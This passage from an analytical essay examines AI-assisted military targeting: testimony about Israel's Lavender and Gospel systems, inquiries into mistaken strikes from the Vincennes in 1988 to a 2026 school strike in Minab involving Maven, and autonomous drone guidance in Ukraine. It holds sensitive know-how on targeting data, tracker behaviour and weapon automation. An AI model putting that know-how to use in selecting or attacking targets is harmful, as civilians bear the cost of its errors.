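A building is easier to locate than a person, who moves around and may lend their phone to someone else. But a building's use can change. If militants met in a flat last month, a database may still link them to the address after a displaced family has moved in. In its review of the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because analysts had discarded the intelligence on objects they had examined and rejected.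 Training on those rejected cases, such as a flat with many late visitors that turned out to be a card club, would teach a classifier to recognise harmless places that look suspicious.

### What the witnesses can establish

Much of the best-known testimony about Lavender comes from one officer, B., who described the 20 seconds he spent on each name, the lowered threshold and the phones passed to relatives. He may not know how long officers in other units spent on each name. The number of people marked has better support because four officers gave it, though perhaps none of them saw the whole list.

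The witnesses also disagree about timing. The army reportedly approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. Another source said that a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza, the tracking systems came to include everyone Lavender had marked. This makes it hard to estimate how many of the 37,000 the military attacked because of their scores.

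The witnesses' accounts are more credible because some of them defended the system, and people have little reason to invent a practice they defend. One argued that checking junior militants individually was not worth an officer's time, and B. trusted the statistics over a soldier who had just lost a friend.

Later publications add less support than their number suggests. The Guardian received the same six accounts before +972 published them, and Fortune (2024) relayed them the day after +972 did. The Guardian's own sources said that in earlier wars officers discussed each person they proposed to target and a legal adviser signed off the decision, but this does not confirm how Lavender worked. *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025) and Downey (2025) also base their arguments on Abraham's reporting. They offer interpretation but no independent evidence about what happened.

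Downey argues that officials use the human in the loop, the person who approves a strike, as an alibi to deny that the killing is automated. In his view, when people did intervene, they tended to widen the category of targets rather than question it. B.'s account supports this, but one officer's experience can't establish it for the whole military. The 2026 experiment in which Israeli personnel distrusted a targeting system doesn't refute it either, since the officers in Gaza described an order to accept the lists.

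The IDF confirms that Lavender and Gospel exist and that analysts use them to find targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis that compares the two accounts, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. The lecture by "Col. Yoav" independently supports the claim that an Israeli system ranked people by likeness and applied a threshold. The figures of 90%, 37,000 and 20 seconds still rest on the witnesses Abraham interviewed. The IDF could test the 20-second figure by publishing how long officers spent on each nomination and how many they rejected.

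*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends corroborating an identification with other intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources, unless the machine rates it as almost certain. A human source would often be useful, but phone signals would add little if the score already came from the same phone.

### If the score triggered the weapon

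If the military instead loaded Lavender's ratings into armed drones that attacked the phone of anyone who scored above 80, the problems with the label and the training data would remain. So would the mistakes about phones, because the drones would locate a phone rather than the person who was rated. If 90% of the marked people were fighters and 85% of their phones were still in their own hands, only about 77% of attacks would be aimed at a fighter who was carrying the phone.

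If the reviewer only listened for a male voice, losing him would matter less than one might expect. But people in the process could at least notice changes. B. saw police officers and civil defence workers appear on the list when the definition widened, and thought it a waste to bomb them. An armed drone would have attacked them. Lowering the threshold, or adding 1,200 names on a slow day, would also become an order to attack, not just to track. A man's score would also stay the same even as he surrendered.

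Such a drone would probably be an autonomous weapon under the UN expert group chair's distinction if officers had loaded only the rule "above 80", but not if they had approved each name. No public evidence shows that Israel has connected Lavender's scores to a weapon in either way. But in 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported, based on internal military documents, that software aboard Hermes drones detects and classifies targets during flight and decides whether to pass the information to forces elsewhere.

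## Inquiries into mistaken attacks

After a mistaken attack, investigators reconstruct the decisions that led to it. They can sometimes compare what the sensors recorded with what the crew believed, which outsiders can rarely do. In each case below, it helps to ask what the data contained, what the system displayed, what people added, and where someone could have caught the error. A person approved or launched each attack, so none involved an autonomous weapon, although the Patriot battery of 2003 came close to being one.

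### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighter jets also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry into the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the USS Vincennes in 1988. He found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded an aircraft climbing steadily in its assigned airway and transmitting a civilian code. Yet crew members told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter, descending and speeding up. An operator had reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14s, but the recordings contained no such code from the airliner. The inquiry suggested that he had left his equipment set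 to the distance of the airfield and may have picked up a reply from a military aircraft there. Fogarty concluded that a colleague then distorted the figures in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario".

The display made this easier because Aegis showed the altitude as a number on a small screen and left it out of the large screens in front of the captain. To find out whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read the number twice and compare the readings in the middle of a gun battle. Kristen Dotterway proposed a further explanation in a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. The data link between the ships had given the airliner a new track number and reused its old one for a distant American aircraft. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read correct figures for the American aircraft, which was descending.

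The captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire after learning of the possible threat. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the same track was not a threat, so the available information was good enough for a correct decision. A weapon that read the altitude and code directly, and had a rule against firing at climbing aircraft with civilian codes, would not have fired on the airliner. But a fighter pilot could exploit that rule by transmitting a civilian code.

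### A Tornado classified as a missile

On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot's software wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

The radar seems to have measured the Tornado's movements correctly. The error was in the target profile, which engineers had based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry considered this profile too broad and wanted one based on the known threat from Iraq. A friendly aircraft should also answer an electronic challenge, but the Tornado's transponder had probably failed without warning its crew, and the battery lacked some of the codes it needed. The display therefore showed the Tornado as an incoming missile,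 and the soldiers had about a minute to react.

The rules allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and taught them little about false alarms. They couldn't consult a headquarters with a wider view because the communications equipment for reaching one was still in transit from the United States. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

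A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, explained in 2005 why such errors were likely. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in a month, within view of about 60 Patriot units, so the radars could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If they made five million and the software dangerously misclassified one in a million, it would have made five dangerous errors. Ten days after the Tornado's loss, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

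This case applies to autonomous weapons more directly than any other in this section. The soldiers knew almost nothing about the Tornado beyond what the software showed, so removing them from the decision to fire would have made little difference. A working link to headquarters might have saved the aircraft, as might a rule requiring the system to track an object for longer before anyone fires.

### Kabul and Barisha

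Human misjudgement led to a mistaken US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at the airport, the drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

American forces had intelligence that the local branch of the Islamic State would use a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. They followed Ahmadi's Corolla for about eight hours. He stopped at a place they associated with the group, and he and his colleagues loaded containers of water that the watchers mistook for explosives. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. He found no violation of the law of war. He also said American forces had never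 found the Corolla that the intelligence was about.

The drone's video was accurate, and no public account mentions a machine that classified the car or its driver. Each new observation could have fitted an aid worker's day as well as a bomber's, so eight hours of surveillance added much less evidence against the driver than the people watching thought. The video also showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch, although Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. Software that detects people might have detected the child, as Maven later detected the shepherd whom an analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice. Said recommended appointing people to challenge the prevailing interpretation before a strike.

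Maven's software reportedly played a part in the October 2019 attack on the Syrian farm worker and his two friends by detecting their vehicle. The attack took place in the village of Barisha during the raid that killed the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The US military rejected the farm worker's claim that it had harmed civilians.

Too little of the record is public to determine where the error occurred. Somebody apparently inferred hostile intent from how the vehicle was moving near a raid at night, but it is unclear whether the ground commander who called in the attack saw the software's detection, or would have noticed the vehicle just as quickly without it. If the detection drew his attention to a vehicle he would otherwise have ignored, the software contributed to the attack even though it labelled the vehicle correctly. The farm worker's account also still conflicts with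 the military's, and the rejection of a claim does not establish that the men in the vehicle were fighters.

### How a school stayed on the target list

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this happened, based on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and spoke to Bloomberg. It says two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds.

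The number of deaths is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead and independent investigators 157, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Iranian state media reported 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. JURIST's *UN decries missile attack on Iran elementary school in emergency debate* (2026) gave at least 170. In March an Iranian-American journalist said in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* that only sources close to the regime had confirmed any figure. The later counts differ by about a tenth, and none of them is a reason to doubt that the building was a school full of children.

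The school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, the country's most powerful military force. A UN fact-finding mission found that the school had been operating since 2016, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the site had new entrances and walls separating it from the base. An image from 2018 shows the walls brightly painted and play markings on the ground beside a football pitch. The American targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

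In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in an intelligence tool. Nobody had connected this tool to the targeting database, so the note never reached the people who later chose the targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises earlier reporting, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The accounts do not explain what these reviews involved. Reviewers may have confirmed only that the building still stood at the listed coordinates, which would not have revealed the changes.

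The imagery used for the strike was seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the walls had been built and the playground painted, so its age can't be the whole explanation. Someone who looked closely might have recognised a school if the images were sharp enough, but a reviewer who already believed the database had little reason to look for one.

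The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on entries that people make by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. During the fighting in Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data were 10 or 20 years old.

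### Checks that did not happen

Planners had to prepare an opening attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high-priority target. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express reports that staff had only days to assess and approve these targets after negotiations with Iran collapsed. Maven let staff do in minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take hours. Someone had entered the Minab site in Maven with its old classification, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day.

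The site still had to go through several stages of human review, in which intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally each look at a target. Officials cited by The New Indian Express said that confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. If five reviewers each investigated a site independently and each noticed half of all wrong entries, only one wrong entry in 32 would get past all five. If they instead only checked that their paperwork agreed with the same database record, every wrong entry would get through, and adding reviewers would not help. The officials' account suggests that the reviews of Minab were much closer to the second case.

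American doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official told reporters that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

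After the Kabul strike, the Biden administration built up teams that provided another check by mapping the civilians around a target and looking for less dangerous ways to attack it. Their review was not mandatory but had become routine. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the teams. According to the Los Angeles Times, some lost about 90% of their staff, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning.

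The officials could not say whether such a review would have saved the school. It would probably have had a better chance than rereading the target file, because its staff start by asking where the civilians are. Someone looking for civilians would pay attention to a wall covered in murals, which someone confirming a naval facility can easily overlook.

A photograph caption published by Fox News mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. If that interval is right, a new image taken after the first missile might have given a last chance to see that the building was a school. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether anyone looked, or whether anyone could still have stopped the second missile.

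### What staff expected of Maven

The officials told Bloomberg that some personnel at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected the system to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. People familiar with its contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the data, and that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

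If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission when no alert appeared. Suppose 50 of 1,000 target entries are outdated. A system that catches 40 of them, with no false alarms, leaves 10 outdated entries among the 960 it has not flagged, or about 1%. If the system does not check for outdated entries, the figure is 5%. A planner who wrongly believes that the check exists will therefore underestimate the risk that an unflagged entry is outdated by a factor of about five.

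Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for facts that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said it had already found some anomalies. The addition supports the company's claim that the earlier version was not built to make such checks, but it also suggests that they were technically feasible and that nobody had asked for them in time. The new function would still need access to the right data, and could have compared the 2019 note with the database only if someone had connected the two. Without the note, it might have compared the site with a public map, a check that some targeting experts favour. Even if it had wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 sound targets, staff would have had only 50 extra sites to examine.

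It is also unclear which part of Maven put the school on the first day's list. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. No published account traces the school to a suggestion by Claude, or to an image classifier that misclassified it as a barracks. As far as anyone has shown, a person had mislabelled the school years earlier, and the software combined that label with other data and passed it on.

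### Data failure, over-reliance or intent

The first public dispute was over whose missile hit the school. The United States and Israel at first denied responsibility, and the Trump administration tried to blame Iran. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. According to Shalev, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The United States has still not formally accepted responsibility.

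Among those who accept that the missiles were American, some attribute the Minab strike to a failure of human record-keeping that could have happened without AI. A 1999 case that closely resembles Minab, and involved no machine-learning system, supports them. During the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence staff placed a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that none of the databases used to check targets had the embassy's correct location, and that no later review had caught the mistake.

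Others put more weight on over-reliance on AI. The officials' account supports this too, since it describes staff who left a check to software that did not perform it. The two explanations are compatible, because the strike would not have happened without the wrong entry, and misplaced trust in Maven would help explain why nobody caught it. To show that this trust made a difference, investigators would need to find someone who skipped a check because of it, and the published accounts mention no such person. Maven's speed may have mattered more. Without that speed, planners might not have been able to prepare 1,000 targets in the time they had, and might have dropped less important sites. Or they might have kept the long list and checked each site even less.

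The gravest accusation is that the attack was deliberate. The UN mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the neighbouring base. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reads this as a finding that the United States intended to strike a civilian target, and points to the repeated hits and to statements by Trump and Hegseth that dismissed precautions against harming civilians.

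Repeated, accurate hits show that somebody aimed at the building, but not that this person knew it was a school, because a wrong database entry would have sent the missiles to the same place. The war crime the mission identified was launching an indiscriminate attack. In its view, the American failure to update the record and confirm that the building was a military objective "went beyond mere negligence". It said that US forces had acted recklessly, which is more serious than an innocent mistake but less serious than a plan to kill children, because they were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

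The mission relied on 73 interviews, satellite images, videos and expert advice, but the United States did not answer its requests. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's. The evidence that verification was feasible is strong, since anyone who looked could see the murals, school signs and playground, but there is weaker evidence that particular people knew of the risk at this site. General remarks by political leaders are little evidence of what an officer in Tampa believed about one building, and the targeting staff apparently never saw the note left by the analyst who knew most.

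Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. The White House and the State Department rejected the UN report and criticized the Human Rights Council, which had commissioned it, without addressing the details of the strike. The journalist who spoke to Fox News said that the school was for the children of Revolutionary Guard sailors and accused Iran of using human shields. Even if both claims are true, the pupils were civilians and the attacker still had to verify the target.

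### The unreleased inquiry

Hegseth announced the Pentagon's formal inquiry in March 2026 and promised to share the truth "when we have it". A general from outside Central Command was to lead it. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. By September, officials had told Bloomberg that the inquiry's report had been nearly complete for months.

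Congress has tried to force the Pentagon to release its report on the Iran school strike. A Senate provision would restrict Hegseth's travel spending until the Pentagon releases information (Stassis, 2026, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*). A House bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, which may give officials a reason not to call it complete. In October, Hegseth's advisers told some staff that they meant to withhold the report until after the midterm elections (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*).

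The elections took place on 3 November, and on 22 November 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike had still not been made public. The findings about Minab therefore depend on what unnamed officials chose to tell reporters. These officials may want to protect their offices, though they also blamed their own command and decisions by its political leaders. If the Pentagon publishes the report, the most useful parts will be the dates of the images, the records of each review, and a log of what Maven displayed and to whom.

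### Errors made, passed on and missed

| Case | What the data contained | The machine's part | Where someone could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Correct altitude and civilian code | Recorded them correctly, displayed the altitude poorly | Comparing two altitude readings |
| Patriot, 2003 | An aircraft's movements, with no friendly reply | Classified the aircraft as a missile | Waiting, or asking headquarters |
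| Barisha, 2019 | A vehicle near a raid | Reportedly detected the vehicle | Unclear from the public record |
| Kabul, 2021 | Accurate video, intelligence about another car | No known classification | Someone assigned to challenge the story |
| Minab, 2026 | A database entry that was years out of date | Passed on the entry and helped to rank the target | A fresh look at the site or the 2019 note |

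Machine classification clearly introduced the error only in the Patriot case, and even there people had written the overly broad profile. At Minab the software passed on a human error. On the Vincennes, a simple arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have corrected the crew's mistake and given them a reason to hold fire. In Kabul, a detector might have provided such a reason by drawing attention to the child.

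An autonomous weapon would have had different weaknesses in each case. Self-persuasion would not have led it to identify an F-14, and it would not have spent eight hours fitting observations of a Corolla into a story unless somebody had programmed it to look for such patterns. It would have repeated the Patriot's mistake. If planners had programmed it to hit whatever building stood at the Minab coordinates, it would have hit the school. A camera and a rule against attacking playgrounds might have prevented this, but only if someone had thought of the rule and the software had recognised the playground from above.

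The Tornado and Minab cases fit the idea of distributed agency well, since several different decisions could each have prevented the attack. The Vincennes and Kabul cases fit it less well, because the people involved had much of the information they needed, and in Kabul they had hours to use it. Official inquiries habitually list contributory factors, so a long list may partly reflect how investigators write reports, and spreading the blame also suits an institution that would prefer not to name anyone.

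### What failures leave out

Investigators open an inquiry when an attack has gone wrong and someone outside the military has noticed. The US military called the Kabul attack a "righteous strike" until journalists reached the family and examined the containers. In Barisha, it rejected the survivor's claim. Mistaken attacks in places that no reporter can reach may never lead to an inquiry, so the known cases are probably not typical.

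The cases where software helped are even harder to find. Suppose a targeting system leads to 20 wrongful attacks in a year and prevents 80 that analysts alone would have carried out. Investigators will have at most 20 files, all on the software's failures and none on the attacks it prevented. Investigations can also understate the software's errors, if analysts quietly reject hundreds of bad nominations and investigators read only about the few they let through. Near misses occasionally become public, as when American forces almost boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's false claim, but nobody publishes a count of them.

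Hindsight also complicates these inquiries, because the painted walls seem impossible to overlook once investigators know that the building was a school. The staff had more than 1,000 sites to consider, and some real military sites probably had sports pitches or new walls as well. Investigators could measure how hard the mistake was to spot by mixing the Minab file with 99 others from the same list and giving them to analysts who did not know the outcome. They could also check a random sample of the first day's targets as thoroughly as they checked Minab's record to estimate how many of the other entries were wrong. The published accounts do not mention either test.

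## Field reports on weapons that recognise targets themselves

A person approved or launched every attack examined in those inquiries, even where software supplied the wrong label. Some weapons complete an attack with their own sensors and software, and the simplest of them have been in service for decades. An anti-radar missile only has to match a radio signal, whereas a drone that searches for lorries has to detect them, locate them and tell them from other vehicles, possibly with nobody looking at the result. The evidence is best for the simplest weapons. For the most autonomous drones, it consists largely of claims by their makers and by governments at war.

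### Radars and incoming missiles

The Harpy breaks off its attack if a radar stops transmitting. Later versions of the HARM, an American missile that also homes on radars, store the signal's location and keep flying towards it, so a crew can no longer save its radar by switching it off. But the missile may hit a place the radar has already left. People choose the area, time and types of radar before launching either weapon, and generally cannot call it back afterwards. In April 1999, during the Kosovo war, a NATO radar-homing missile went astray and hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, the capital of neighbouring Bulgaria.

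Air-defence guns in automatic mode use slightly more data, including each object's speed and course. The crew of a Phalanx decides when to switch on automatic mode and, if it reacts in time, can stop the gun. In February 1991, Iraq fired a missile towards the American battleship Missouri, and the ship released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. According to a Pentagon report on depleted uranium in the Gulf War, the Phalanx on a nearby frigate was in automatic mode and locked on to the chaff. Four of its rounds hit the Missouri.

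Ukraine is automating its defence against Shaheds, the slow attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* claims that new interceptor drones destroy Shaheds autonomously, and that one developer can automate 95% of the process. The ministry does not explain the other 5%, which could be the order to attack. In *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia*, the manufacturer SkyFall told Varenikova that its interceptors had made only dozens of AI-assisted hits among thousands of interceptions, and that people still took part in the crucial steps. Shaheds are well suited to automation because they have a distinctive shape and carry nobody, and Ukraine has closed its airspace to civilian flights. A false alarm would mostly waste an interceptor or destroy a friendly drone.

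### Following a marked target

The most common kind of machine guidance in Ukraine takes over only after a pilot has picked a target. It runs on FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. The pilot steered the drone towards an old car and selected it on his monitor. When a red flash showed that the drone had locked on, he let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The system can steer the drone for up to the last 500 metres.

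A typical tracker stores the part of the image that the pilot marked. In each new frame it searches for the best match near where it expects the target, then steers the drone to keep the match in the centre. It also updates the stored image as the target turns or appears larger. The Kyiv Independent compares this to the focus tracking in an ordinary camera. The tracker does not test whether the object is military, so the drone chased the old car just as it would have chased an armoured vehicle. The pilot decides what the target is and whether to attack it, and the software only tracks its position. The Pentagon's directive classifies such a drone as semi-autonomous.

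Armies want this guidance mainly because of jamming, which tends to cut the radio link as the drone gets close. Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, which relays the New York Times, describes a Ukrainian crew attacking Russian drone operators in a warehouse near the village of Borysivka. After jamming stopped two ordinary drones, the crew received a Bumblebee, a drone from a company run by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The pilot selected the building, pressed a button and soon lost contact with the drone, which carried on and hit the building. Another drone filmed the explosion, but nobody could tell whether soldiers were inside.

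Once the link is gone, the pilot can no longer abort. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour needs 18 seconds for the last 500 metres. A pedestrian can walk 25 metres in that time, far enough to step out of a house and reach the car the drone is chasing. The drone's camera may record him, but the tracker follows only the car. If smoke or trees hide the car, the tracker may also switch to something that resembles it. Designers could make the drone dive into an empty field when the match becomes poor, but it would then miss some real targets.

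Other systems work from images taken earlier. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) describes tests in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a target from several angles and passed the data to a cheaper attack drone, which used landmarks to find its way back to the target over distances of 100 kilometres or more. At 100 kilometres an hour, a 100-kilometre flight takes an hour, and a parked rocket launcher could leave in that time.

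### How common it is, and how often it hits

Machine guidance was rare in 2024. Only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine ordered that year, or roughly 0.5%, definitely had it, according to a study by Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS (reported in Breaking Defense, 2025). Use has clearly grown since, although there seems to be no comparable public count for 2026. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly The Fourth Law's drone, NPR reports, and the ministry wants computer vision on every drone at the front "as quickly as possible", which implies that many still lack it. The Bumblebee's manufacturer says the drone had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025.

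Claims about hit rates are harder to assess. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that in preliminary results, his products had raised the share of one brigade's drones that hit their targets from 20% to 80%. Euromaidan Press, citing Forbes, reported that the commander of a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit, who goes by "Michael", said a skilled pilot with good equipment could match the 80% that developers claim. His unit's tests were inconclusive, and the target had to stand out clearly from its background.

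Both men could be right, since a tracker may help a novice a great deal but an expert very little unless the signal is jammed. A pilot called Mex told Reuters that his crew could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without the extra guidance (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025).

The percentages also depend on which flights are counted. Suppose 100 drones take off. Forty crash, lose their link or find nothing to attack, and the other 60 lock on to a target. If 48 of those 60 hit it, the hit rate is 80% of locks but 48% of launches. Comparing 80% of locks with an older figure of 20% of launches would overstate how much the guidance helps. A brigade could get a fair comparison by switching the guidance on for a random half of its flights and counting hits per launch, but nobody seems to have published one.

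### How strikes become training data

A drone needs far more training data to recognise a tank by itself than to follow a marked object. Ukraine has collected this data from its own combat flights. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that a platform called Avengers AI Labs holds more than five million annotated frames, mainly from DELTA, the Ukrainian army's battle-management system. Palantir helped set up a second collection, the Brave1 Dataroom, which includes ordinary and thermal images of drones in flight. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access to it. SkyFall trained its interceptor on over 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions because it could never have launched enough replica Shaheds.

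Companies train their models inside a secure environment and cannot download the footage. They then load the models on to drones, whose cameras can record footage for training the next version. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* adds that companies also gather footage from their own operations and from social media, and that they can retrain small models quickly when conditions change. The cycle is slower for outside users because Ukraine delays releasing the Avengers data to protect its soldiers.

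Neither the ministry nor Livingstone says who labels the frames. Soldiers who mark targets in DELTA during the fighting may supply some of the labels, though this is a guess. If they do, the label "enemy vehicle" will often mean a vehicle on the Russian side of the front. Soldiers on both sides drive ordinary vans and pickups, and a model that learns from strikes on these vehicles may treat any van as a target. This mistake would do little harm along a trench line that civilians have left, but it would do more harm on a road a hundred kilometres behind it.

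The footage also over-represents targets that are easy to see. Suppose an army has 100 rocket launchers, 40 in the open and 60 under camouflage nets. Ukrainian pilots find and film 36 of those in the open and 12 of those under nets, so three quarters of the launchers in the training data are in the open. If the trained model recognises 90% of launchers in the open and 20% of those under nets, it will recognise about 73% when tested on other footage with the same mix. In the field, where most launchers are under nets, it will recognise 48%.

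A gap like this might explain why two figures seem to conflict. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports a claim by Ukraine's defence ministry that systems trained on its data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. The Ukrainian developer who spoke to Military Times said that automatic targeting detects less than half of targets because of camouflage. The ministry can calculate a percentage only of targets that somebody eventually found, so its figure leaves out those that stayed hidden. The two figures may also describe different software, since a headquarters has more computing power than a small drone.

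The enemy's response widens the gap. If the launchers under nets survive and crews cover more of the others, until 80 of the 100 are hidden, the same model will recognise only 34%. The launchers it misses may also be left out of the next training set. Annotators can correct some of this once a launcher's firing has revealed its position, by going back to older video and labelling it in frames where nobody had noticed it. Decoys need similar attention, because fake Ukrainian rocket launchers routinely trick Russian drone operators and machine vision is even easier to fool, according to Breaking Defense.

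### Sent to search an area

Some drones search for their own targets. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) relays a BBC report on the Hornet, another drone from Schmidt's company. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the publisher Janes, said Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough target area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them on to military targets as they found them. The attacks have concentrated on supply vehicles and routes, including those to Crimea. If a Hornet works as Brown describes, people choose the area, time, type of target and number of drones, and software selects each individual target.

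It could then easily pick the wrong one. The head of a company that built a combat model with the Avengers data said the model's rate of false signals during training was below 5%, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*. This could mean that fewer than 5% of its alerts were wrong, or that it flagged fewer than 5% of harmless objects. The second reading is much less reassuring. If the model flagged 5% of harmless objects on the earlier road with 9,950 civilian vehicles and 50 military ones, it would flag about 500 civilian vehicles and at most 50 military ones.

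It is unclear how often the Hornet selects targets without human involvement. A Ukrainian expert told UNN, for *Without GPS and constant communication*, that AI helps to select and recognise targets in practically every published strike on distant Russian logistics. But if a video comes from the attacking drone's own camera, the drone had a working link almost until impact, so a person may have been watching and may have approved the target. If the video shows a box around a lorry, viewers can't tell from the box whether software or a pilot put it there.

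Promotional descriptions have misled people before. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, the Russian makers of the Lancet-3 munition promoted it as able to recognise targets, but combat footage did not show it going after camouflaged ones, and Western experts doubted how automated it was.

### Kargu-2 and the Chasiv Yar claim

The best-known candidate for the first autonomous attack on people involved the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated in 2020. The panel said the systems could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

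The panel did not say that a machine had killed people on its own initiative, though many news outlets read its report that way. It described what the Kargu-2 could do, but identified no attack in which one had chosen its target and no person one had killed. "Remotely engaged" could also describe an attack by an operator using a control stick. The chief executive of the manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. He had an obvious interest in saying this, but the panel published no flight record that would contradict him.

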